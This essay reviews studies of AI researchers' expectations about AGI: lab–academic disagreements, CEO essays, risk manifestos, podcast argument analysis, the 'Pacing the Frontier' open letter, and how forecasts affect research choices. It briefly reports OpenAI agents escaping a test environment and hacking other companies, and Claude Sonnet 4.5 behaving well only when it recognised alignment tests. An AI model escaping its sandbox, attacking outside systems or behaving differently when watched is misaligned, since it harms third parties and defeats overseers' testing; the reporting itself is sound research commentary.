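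The limit is hard to define. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger fairly well, but nobody knows how to measure it. A test score is easy to measure, but an AI could pass the test without being dangerous, or fail it and still be dangerous. One forecasting researcher thought no definition could completely avoid this problem.

Governments would also have to enforce the limit. A lab scientist said verification would be a nightmare, and others feared it would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a limit could come too early and prevent useful research, or come too late to be useful. One former lab researcher nevertheless saw an advantage in fixed rules, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule gives a company less room to argue that its case is different.

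Sceptics of red lines often preferred transparency. They proposed requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and to let outsiders see which models they use internally. In the results, five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it directly. Field and colleagues say in the abstract that almost all participants favoured such measures, and Field's essay describes agreement on greater visibility as universal. The other participants may well have supported transparency too, but Field and colleagues give no count that would justify "almost all".

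Transparency would help with the danger participants expected from internal models, since outsiders can't respond to systems they don't know about. But it postpones part of the difficulty with red lines, which is deciding how much automation is too much. If a company reports that AI now does 90 per cent of its research, a government still has to make that decision, though with better information.

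### Why do labs and universities disagree?

Current lab staff mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought that a conceptual breakthrough was missing. All the lab employees said that their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI, but one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about it.

Lab staff emphasised direct experience. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and the arguments about its limits that later proved false. Academics also reason from past predictions, but they remember decades of failed promises about AI.

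Labs and academia also reward different opinions. One lab scientist said that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another believed that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. Academics partly confirmed this. A professor called scepticism a cultural habit in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a doctoral student said that people who discuss an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots. Such habits can affect what academics say in public more than what they believe, so anonymous interviews are a good way to study them.

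Lab participants also mentioned selection, saying that people who strongly believe in the technology are more likely to leave a university for a lab, which also offers higher salaries and larger research budgets. The Information reports that labs are hiring away many professors of computer science, economics and even philosophy, but this doesn't show that strong believers are more likely to move.

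More sceptical participants pointed to money, since labs depend on investors, who reward bold promises, while academics depend on reviewers, who look for mistakes. Deliberate hype can't easily explain what lab scientists said in confidential interviews, because investors wouldn't know who had said it. But commercial pressure could still influence their sincere beliefs, because people whose careers and savings depend on a company's success have a reason to find its plans convincing.

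The study can't show how much each explanation contributes, because they all predict the same result. A lab scientist who expects full automation within three years might have joined the lab because she already believed this, changed her mind after seeing an unreleased model, picked up the opinion from her colleagues, or come to believe it because the value of her shares depends on it. Field and colleagues interviewed each participant only once, when all these influences could already have shaped their views.

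The four former lab employees had mixed views about the path to automation, although they too had seen rapid progress from the inside. This is weak evidence that experience alone doesn't convince everyone. But they may have left because of doubts, or their knowledge may have been out of date.

The professor from China described Chinese AI companies as very focused on applications and on making money, with little interest in an intelligence explosion. If that is accurate, commercial pressure doesn't always lead people to believe in one, though its effect may depend on a company's products and investors. This is one person's impression of a large industry, and Field and his co-authors call their international evidence speculative.

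The divide has exceptions, including the professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and the frontier-lab scientist who expected gradual change. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Their collaboration shows that some leading academics take the question seriously, but it isn't evidence of what ordinary professors think.

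A better test would follow researchers over time. An interviewer could question people who have just received job offers from frontier labs, then interview them again a year later, whether or not they accepted. If those who accepted were already more confident at the first interview, that would suggest selection. If the two groups started with similar views and diverged afterwards, something about working at a lab would be the more likely cause. To separate the effect of experience with the models from that of financial interest, a lab could also let academics with no stake in the company use its internal models for several months.

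## What can forum posts, essays and open letters show about researchers' expectations?

Unlike the lab scientists whom Field and colleagues interviewed in confidence, people who write essays, manifestos and open letters know that investors, regulators and colleagues may read them. But public texts are easy to obtain and usually dated. A podcast from 2018 records what a guest said before anyone knew how the next eight years would turn out, while an interviewer asking about 2018 today would have to rely on the guest's memory.

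### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett closely read Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* to compare how they argue. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's is ten times as long. Altman published his on 23 September 2024 and Amodei published his in October, although Barkett's introduction dates each essay a month later. Barkett found four rhetorical moves that he believes the essays share.

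Barkett calls one of these moves self-exemption, in which the author distances himself from AI hype and then makes enormous claims of his own. Amodei writes that he dislikes company leaders talking like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts that AI could defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan. For Altman, Barkett's only evidence is a sentence conceding that the story will not be entirely positive. Altman admits risk there without denying that he is a prophet, so the move is much clearer in Amodei's essay.

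Teleological naturalization means presenting a technology as the next step in history when it depends on decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and puts the Intelligence Age next. He sums up decades of competing research as "deep learning worked", without mentioning the people who backed it. Amodei argues that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get it there faster. This is weak evidence that he considers AGI itself inevitable, because the passage is about political values and he hedges it as "a statistical tendency".

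Barkett uses the term "qualified acknowledgment" for when a writer admits a problem and immediately explains why it won't prevent a good outcome. Altman brings up job losses, then says that most jobs will change more slowly than people think and that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data, but still guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

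The last move is implicit indispensability. The author describes a future that humanity can reach only through companies like his, but hardly mentions his own. Amodei refers to Anthropic only twice. Neither man discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and both use a "we" that can mean humanity or the company.

Barkett concludes that the shared rhetoric comes at least partly from the two companies' position, because their leaders have such different personalities and good reasons to sound different. He concedes that imitation and market pressure may also contribute. The rhetoric may also be common to hopeful essays about any new technology. Similar essays by the heads of gene-therapy or fusion companies would help to settle that.

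Barkett accepts that the essays are good for business, because talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and humanitarian aims reassure regulators, but he thinks this explanation is incomplete. In his view, an executive who writes such an essay also helps to create the role of authorised steward of humanity's future, and then appears to speak in that role. Readers may not accept the executive in it.

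He also argues that these visions make alternatives hard to imagine, including a future in which AI develops at a different pace. By July 2026 both essayists were discussing that alternative. Amodei had signed an open letter about pacing AI development, and Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The essays evidently hadn't kept either man from considering a different pace. Two texts from one autumn are also a poor guide to what executives expect two years later. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), another discourse analysis of AI executives, examines change over time as one of its three subjects.

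### Do executives speak for their researchers?

Critics can object that this kind of analysis mistakes executives' rhetoric for researchers' beliefs. An engineer at Anthropic might consider *Machines of Loving Grace* naive, or might expect everything in it to happen sooner. Barkett makes no claims about staff, but readers would make this mistake if they took the essays to represent what "the labs" believe.

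Sociologists of expectations can reply that a public vision influences funding and recruitment whether or not the staff believe it. This is a good reason to study the essays, but it changes the question from what researchers expect to what a vision causes. The claim also needs its own evidence, and Barkett doesn't show that either essay attracted an investor or a recruit. Somebody could ask new employees what they read before applying and whether it affected their choice. Until then, the essays are good evidence of what two companies wanted the public to imagine, but they provide little evidence of what anyone else who works there expects.

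### Manifestos from three camps

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text to represent each of three camps in the debate about AI risk. The table gives their reading of each text.

| Camp | Text | Expected future | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | Misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity or wipes it out | Governments halt or strictly limit development, using an international "off switch" |
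| Accelerationism | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) | Technology and markets bring growing abundance | Regulation and pessimism could slow it down |
| Critical AI scholarship | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2022) | AI entrenches existing inequality | Affected communities redirect the technology or refuse it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find a common determinism in the three texts, because each presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. "Determinism" is too strong a word. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation isn't denying that anyone has a choice, and DAIR even insists that people can decline to build a technology. It would be fairer to say that each text offers very few ways to avoid the future it describes. That finding is still useful, because a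 government that accepts one of these accounts will consider fewer policies.

*The Problem* partly makes up for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's absence from McLean's interviews. But it is a poor substitute for interviewing the whole camp. McLean's respondents were divided over the takeover story, and a manifesto written to state an organisation's position has to leave out most of the disagreement that an interviewer would hear.

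### Talks and podcasts

*Socio Technical Imaginaries of the Future among AI Pioneers* examines TED talks and podcast interviews from 2005 to 2025 by people nominated for TIME magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. It uses software to identify topics and measure emotional tone, and regression analysis to compare groups of speakers. The dominant tone was optimistic and centred on business and industrial progress, though there was also more ambivalent talk of ethical and existential dangers. White and Asian men with advanced degrees were more optimistic, while women, Black or Brown speakers and people with less formal education were more critical.

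Some of that difference may come from people's jobs. If more of the women on the lists study AI's harms and more of the men run companies, they would sound different even if gender had no influence. The setting also affects tone, since a TED audience expects an inspiring talk. Tone is only loosely related to expectations, because two speakers who both predict AGI within five years can sound cheerful or despairing about it.

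Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at arguments instead. They took episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Claude and a DeepSeek model did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers. For existential risk, the procedure went like this:

1. The models extracted what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and the premises that support them. Across all topics, this produced 1,943 conclusions.
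2. They labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. They also added premises that a guest seemed to rely on without stating them.
3. They paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, which gives 9,222 pairs. After the removal of 40 pairs in which a guest would have been arguing with himself or herself, 9,182 remained. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of these.
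4. In each contradictory pair, the models looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a root if it didn't depend on another one.

One pair was Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, their disagreement comes mainly from different views on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

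If disagreements were spread randomly across premises, each type of premise would make up the same share of the roots as it does of all premises. The table compares these two shares.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

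Guests disagreed mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and otherwise about definitions. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, a view that resembles the "tool" cluster in Field's survey. Twelve pessimists feared a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans.

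Values play a small role partly because hardly anyone defends extinction. Guests could still differ over how much risk is worth taking for new medicines, but they often leave such judgements unstated. The models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value premises in the collection. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. The earlier adversarial collaboration on AI risk also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts, after months of discussion that could have revealed hidden values. The small role of values is therefore a fairly convincing finding about people who argue about AI in public. However, Koçak and colleagues warn that a guest's stated reasoning may differ from the private reasoning behind the opinion, and one host chose all the guests.

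### Forum posts

Many researchers who would not be invited onto podcasts post on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Large collections of this writing already exist, including the one gathered for *Understanding AI alignment research*. Tracing topics through such a collection is easy, but working out what the community expects is much harder, because a few people may have written most of the posts.

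Counting posts can misrepresent how common a prediction is among the people who post, because some of them post far more than others. Suppose that 100 people post about AGI in one year. Five of them write 60 posts each and always predict AGI within five years. The other 95 write one post each, and 19 of them make the same prediction. The prediction then appears in 319 of the 395 posts, or 81 per cent, but only 24 per cent of the authors made it.

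Two studies of Reddit partly limit the influence of prolific users. *Technically Love* (2026) used software to sort 3,383 posts about romance with AI into topics, and three reviewers read a sample from each. The sample roughly matched the mix of authors in the whole collection. This stops one person from dominating it by chance, but someone who wrote a tenth of the posts would still supply about a tenth of the sample. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) left out replies to comments so that a long argument between two users wouldn't count for too much. Someone who wrote many new posts would keep their influence under either method. To correct for this, a forum study should give every author equal weight and also report the results by post.

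A study that labels posts with software would need people to check a sample of the labels by hand, because a post that mentions AGI in 2027 may contain the author's own forecast, a summary of somebody else's, or a short story. Writers often publish the same piece on several forums, so the analyst has to remove duplicates. Vote totals don't show how many readers agree with a post, because votes from established LessWrong users count for more.

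Even a careful count of posts leaves out people who read but never post, who may include lab employees wary of their employers. A short survey of all account holders, linked to their posting histories with their consent, would show whether those who post are typical.

### An open letter from lab employees

Signing a letter takes less effort than writing a post, so an open letter can include people who otherwise say nothing in public. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to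 SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) explained that the signatories had asked only for the means to slow AI down if necessary, but CNN's report by Gold opened with staff urging the government to slow it down. A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse the warning about a real risk and considered the risk worth preparing for. It doesn't show how likely the signer thinks the danger is or when they expect it. The statement contains no dates or probabilities and doesn't mention AGI. Its sentence about automation being close describes what companies believe, so an employee who thinks her own company is mistaken could sign it honestly.

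In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi praises the open letter's vagueness because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. He also quotes at length Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complains that "emerging risks" might mean today's models breaking into other companies' systems or future machines replacing humanity.

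*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories and the public comments that seventy of them added. The commenters all signed the same three paragraphs, but their expectations differ. A Meta engineer expects superhuman AI in three to ten years. An anonymous Anthropic employee says that people inside the companies debate whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or four. Another Anthropic employee doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. A data scientist at Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely, while a manager at Anthropic calls the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, but would prefer a planned attempt to a rushed one. Only about 6 per cent of signatories commented, so the full range of opinion may be wider.

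The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Later that day, Andrew Trask compared the growing totals with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed (figures reproduced by thezvi). The signatories include a recruiter and an account executive, so these aren't percentages of researchers. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company.

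About nine in ten Anthropic employees had therefore not signed, and nobody knows why. Some may reject the statement, distrust the US government, dislike petitions or not have heard about the letter in time. Amodei signed the letter, Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work, which probably made signing easier for employees of both companies. Meta declined to comment to CNN, so its employees may have needed more conviction to sign. Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names from the public list, which suggests that many still saw some risk in signing.

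A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, an incident that rattled even Altman, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories may therefore have worried about losing control of AI for only a few days, and others for years.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing, saying that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Someone could sensibly sign to change other people's expectations in this way even if she thought a dangerous acceleration fairly unlikely.

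## Do expectations about AGI shape which problems researchers choose?

A research problem can occupy someone for years, so researchers who mean what they say about AGI should choose problems that reflect it. Expectations about AGI could shape their work in four ways. Researchers' timelines may determine which projects seem worth starting, and their threat models may determine which failures they study. Their theories of change may determine where they work and whether they publish. Grants, prizes, fellowships and career advice may also reward some expectations over others, in which case researchers' choices could follow a funder's forecast regardless of what they believe themselves.

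Most of the evidence is researchers' own explanations of their choices. Observable behavior, such as a team dropping a topic, is better evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show why.

### Do timelines decide which projects seem worth starting?

A hypothetical example shows why expectations about AGI might shape which problems researchers choose. Suppose a one-year project is worth 1 and a six-year project is worth 3, but each counts only if it is finished before AGI arrives. If the chance that AGI arrives in any given year is *h*, the short project has an expected value of (1 − *h*). The long one has an expected value of 3(1 − *h*)^6, because it counts only if six years in a row pass without AGI arriving.

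| Yearly chance of AGI (*h*) | Even chance of AGI within | One-year project | Six-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.95 | 2.21 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The short project becomes the better choice when the yearly chance of AGI reaches just under 20 per cent. A researcher who sees an even chance of AGI within five years, or about 13 per cent a year, should therefore still start the six-year project. She probably won't finish it in time, but it is worth 1.31 to her, against 0.87 for the short one.

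The example holds the yearly chance of AGI constant, whereas many people expect it to rise. It gives no value to half-finished work or to anything finished after AGI arrives. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could help her complete the long project in two years instead of six. Most importantly, it assumes that she does only one project. If she had six good one-year ideas and worked through them in turn, they would be worth about 5 in total at a yearly chance of 5 per cent, and the long project would have to be worth almost 7 to beat them. At 30 per cent, it would have to be worth 17.5. A higher chance of AGI makes long projects less attractive in both versions, but the switching point depends on values that nobody has measured.

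Google DeepMind's safety researchers reason in a similar way in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They argue that forecasts vary too much for anyone to rule out "short timelines", in which AI matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks before the end of this decade. They don't predict this outcome, but they conclude that developers need "anytime" measures they can add to current systems whenever necessary. The researchers therefore leave out more foundational research, which might make AI safer in the end but could take many years.

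This stated reason is directly about how long projects take. It also suggests that studies that record only a median date may be recording the wrong number, because someone who thinks AGI is probably 20 years away could still choose quick projects if she takes the small chance of an early arrival seriously enough. But a company's safety staff might concentrate on current systems whenever they expect AGI, because those are the models they have and the ones their employer sells. The researchers themselves describe their focus on current techniques as partly pragmatic. Their statement covers the scope of one paper and doesn't show that anyone at the company gave up a long project.

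A different team at Google DeepMind did change course. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and turned to problems on which it can measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had told McLean a couple of years earlier that mechanistic interpretability was in the "big if true" category. Nanda (2025) explained the change in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which stressed work that researchers can test on today's models. It is unusual to have a researcher's views on record from both before and after a change of direction.

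*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, offers shorter timelines as an explanation, describing slow, ambitious interpretability as a hard sell "when safety pressure is high and timelines are short". The team itself mentioned rapid AI progress, which had created new opportunities and challenges, and its own disappointing results. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team predicted that classifiers built from these parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Those results could have led a team to drop the method even if it expected AGI in 2100.

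Expectations about AGI may still have affected how long the team was willing to keep trying. The team says it aims to help AGI go well, and it concedes that the more ambitious goals might be achievable with enough time and investment. The time available depends on when AGI arrives. A long-standing critic of the field who read *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanked Nanda for explaining himself because "most people pivot quietly". If so, the public explanations come from an unusual minority of the researchers who change direction.

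Outside the safety community, the best evidence comes from Gates's interviews with 97 machine learning researchers. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that people who expected AGI sooner were more interested in doing alignment research. However, when Gates asked about starting such work, researchers wanted to know which projects were close to their current interests and skills, and those who weren't interested often cited other priorities or the wrong background. Prior training may therefore limit the choice before expected timelines have any influence. Expected timelines also did not predict who reported doing something new at work five or six months later, but only about 12 people did, so Gates could easily have missed a modest relationship.

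### Do threat models decide which failures researchers study?

Evan Hubinger's answers to McLean fit well with the idea that expectations about AGI shape which problems researchers choose. He regarded deception as the main danger and favoured interpretability because he thought only that could rule deception out. Google DeepMind's researchers reason similarly in their plan. They expect future systems to learn from feedback on their actions and eventually to become more capable than the people giving it, so they work on "amplified oversight", which is meant to help people judge such systems. They add that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new approach to building AI replaced the current one. Researchers rarely state so clearly which change in their expectations would make them choose different problems.

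Publications show some of what researchers choose to study. Critics of research on scheming have pointed out that most papers claiming to find it come from people who had already argued that AGI may be near. We would expect this pattern if researchers chose problems based on their threat models, but they also study failures because they have encountered them.

An example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda's team describes. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. People who fear deceptive AI had warned of this sort of problem, and their warnings may have helped the team guess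 what had happened. Still, any company would have had a reason to investigate a safety test that had stopped working, whatever its staff believed about AGI.

Employers can also influence which problems researchers choose. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides. A researcher who expects trouble getting a paper approved may study a failure that is less embarrassing to her employer, even if she still thinks another is more dangerous. Anyone who inferred her threat model from her publications would then get it wrong.

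### Do theories of change decide where people work and publish?

The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was known for theoretical research on alignment. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. Its staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) describes its goal throughout its history as ensuring that the long-term future goes well. That goal stayed the same, but MIRI changed its work when its view of how to reach the goal changed.

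Because MIRI gave its reasons and then acted on them, this is stronger evidence than an interview answer. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because "in time" depends on both how soon AGI arrives and how hard alignment is. Politics had also changed. The strategy update refers readers to newspaper reports of industry leaders warning about extinction, and such publicity could make policy work look more promising even to someone whose forecast hadn't changed.

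Researchers may also come up with a theory of change after making the choice it is supposed to explain. When McLean asked Richard Ngo for the theory of change behind the research he favoured, Ngo replied, "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to". A handful of McLean's other respondents thought people in the field already spend too much time on such theories. Most interviewees are probably less frank than Ngo and will usually offer a theory of change when asked, even if they picked the topic because it was interesting.

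Ngo nevertheless thinks that theories of change have a real and harmful influence. In a comment on the DeepMind team's post, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their discoveries would change the world before making them. He believes that people who reason this way avoid the most important scientific work. Another commenter replied that many researchers expect to reduce the risk substantially through small improvements, without first understanding intelligence from first principles. Neither doubts that theories of change influence research, but they disagree about whether the influence is harmful.

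Pay and access to advanced models are more ordinary explanations for where researchers work. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the most advanced models. Some employees say they have little more access than academics, but the belief can attract people even if it is wrong. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. An outside observer can't easily distinguish a researcher who joins a lab because she thinks safety work has the most effect there from one who wants better models or more money.

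Opinions about AGI differ between workplaces. The few safety researchers in Field's survey mostly wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", while industry professionals were more divided and some preferred rapid development. But Field surveyed everyone only once so, as with the confidence of lab employees, we can't tell whether respondents chose jobs that suited their opinions or formed those opinions at work.

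Publishing habits are equally hard to interpret. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that some people are reluctant to write papers because they expect AGI soon. But around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind began to commercialise their products, they tightened control over what staff could publish. Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers still having room for research without a commercial use. If lab employees published less after 2022, either explanation could account for it. Comparing them with researchers at non-profits, who have no product to protect, would help, because company rules couldn't entirely explain a decline in both groups.

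### Do funders and career advisers reward some expectations over others?

Funders' expectations about AGI could certainly influence which problems researchers choose. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. A small circle of such donors also funds much of the training for newcomers, including the MATS and ARENA programmes. The career advice and prize competitions that Ahmed and colleagues studied add to this influence. But this evidence covers only what funders do, and doesn't establish whether researchers would have chosen other problems without that influence.

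The popularity of mechanistic interpretability is the most discussed example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study interpretability, joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". All three know the field well, but these are their impressions, and none of them counted how many students changed topic because of a grant. Interpretability also offered new methods and unsolved puzzles, which attract young scientists in any field.

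Shared beliefs make it hard to isolate the effect of funding on which topics researchers choose. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the forum version of McLean's report, points out that grantees vary greatly. One independent group might get 5 per cent of its budget from Open Philanthropy, while another gets nearly all of it and works in the same office. If funding determines topics, the second group should follow the funder's priorities more closely. But that group probably already agreed more with the funder, which may be why it applied.

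Researchers are rewarded for some choices for reasons unrelated to AGI. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, analyse their own experiences as graduate students in AI, using notes from 16 hours of discussion. They describe a data science course that graded the final project by its place on a leaderboard and kept them so busy that they easily put off their ethical concerns. Students trained like this may come to prefer problems with a clear score, however soon they expect AGI. Three people's experiences can't show how common such training is, but it could explain a preference for benchmarks that might otherwise be attributed to expecting AGI soon.

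### Why do technical researchers seldom study people?

*Studying People to Study AI*, by Jessica Bo and colleagues in Toronto and Montreal, gives more detail on how researchers make choices, though it covers their choice of methods rather than problems. The team wanted to know why people who work on AI's effects on humans so rarely collect data from humans, for example through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Of the 93, 32 did mainly technical work, 25 worked on governance, 10 worked on normative questions such as ethical theory, and 26 were sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people around it. The team recruited most participants through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and only seven worked in industry.

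Researchers in all the disciplines valued research with human participants more than they practised it. Sociotechnical researchers did more of it than technical or governance researchers, and wanted to do more. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines.

Respondents also rated several methods for studying four possible harms: programmers losing their skills, minority languages disappearing, misaligned AI causing human extinction, and biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. For a serious harm that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller, so they still favoured human methods by about 0.42 points. When Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue these methods, they mean relative to sociotechnical researchers.

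The table gives average ratings, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), of how much different barriers had affected people's own ability to do human research. It includes the small normative group only in the overall average.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
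| Unsure how to do such studies | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Prefer to use existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Lack of time ranked highest overall, at 2.6. The disciplines didn't differ significantly on time, funding or participants, but they did on ethics approval, uncertainty about methods and the preference for existing data. Sociotechnical researchers were least troubled by all three, which makes sense given their experience running studies.

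One researcher who was interviewed lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. This second researcher also described a colleague who was running a large study with human participants and just wanted to go back to building a benchmark, which takes a few months and "then it's done".

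Bo and colleagues didn't ask respondents when they expected AGI, so we can't tell from their study whether this preference for quick work reflects short timelines. The closest they came was finding that respondents' preference for human methods was 0.33 points weaker for future harms than for current ones. To distinguish current from future harms, they asked how likely it was that each harm had already appeared. Someone who expects AGI next year and someone who expects it in 2080 can give the same answer, for example that AI has not yet wiped out humanity. Researchers also have a practical reason to use other methods for future harms, since they can't interview the victims of something that hasn't happened.

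Two other results suggest that training matters more than expectations, at least for the choice of method. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about how serious the four harms were but preferred different methods. Governance researchers were more likely than technical researchers to think the harms had already appeared, but they didn't do significantly more human research overall. They did use qualitative methods more.

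AGI does come up in one interview, in which a student said that their adviser "just wants to improve on the benchmarks and achieve AGI", so the student planned to slip more important questions into a doctorate that would look like ordinary AI research. The adviser's ambition affected the work of a student who didn't share it, and a survey that covered only the student's views on AGI would miss this influence.

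A similar study would provide evidence about expectations only if it collected a timeline and a threat model from every participant and compared people with the same training and similar resources. If technical researchers who expect AGI within five years avoided slow human studies more than those who expect it in thirty, timelines would be a plausible reason. The study would also have to record research topics, because a researcher's choice of method reveals little about which problem she thinks is urgent. She can study deception, for example, by interviewing people or by running a benchmark.

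### What would establish causation?

Even a strong correlation between short timelines and certain topics wouldn't show which causes which, because people who work on AGI safety spend their days with colleagues who expect AGI soon and may adopt their forecasts. In a better study, investigators would follow the same researchers for several years and ask them every six months when they expect AGI, what they fear, what they are working on and which projects they have recently turned down. The rejected projects matter because a completed paper doesn't show what the researcher would otherwise have done. The investigators could then compare the answers with papers and grant records to see whether forecasts or topics changed first.

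No published study appears to have tested whether researchers' forecasts change before their topics do. Even if forecasts do change first, they may not cause the change of topic. An impressive new model could change both, the forecast immediately and the topic a year later, once the researcher had finished her old project. Investigators therefore need an event that surprised some researchers much more than others, or one that changed researchers' funding without changing their forecasts.

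The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could be the surprise used to test whether expectations affect which problems researchers choose. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that it had moved to 2047 by the 2023 survey. Gates recorded the expectations of 97 researchers shortly before the release, and an investigator could look up what they have published since. Those who said that AGI would never come, or not for 200 years, presumably had more to revise than those who expected it within 50 years. If they changed topics more than colleagues in the same subfield, that would suggest that expectations matter.

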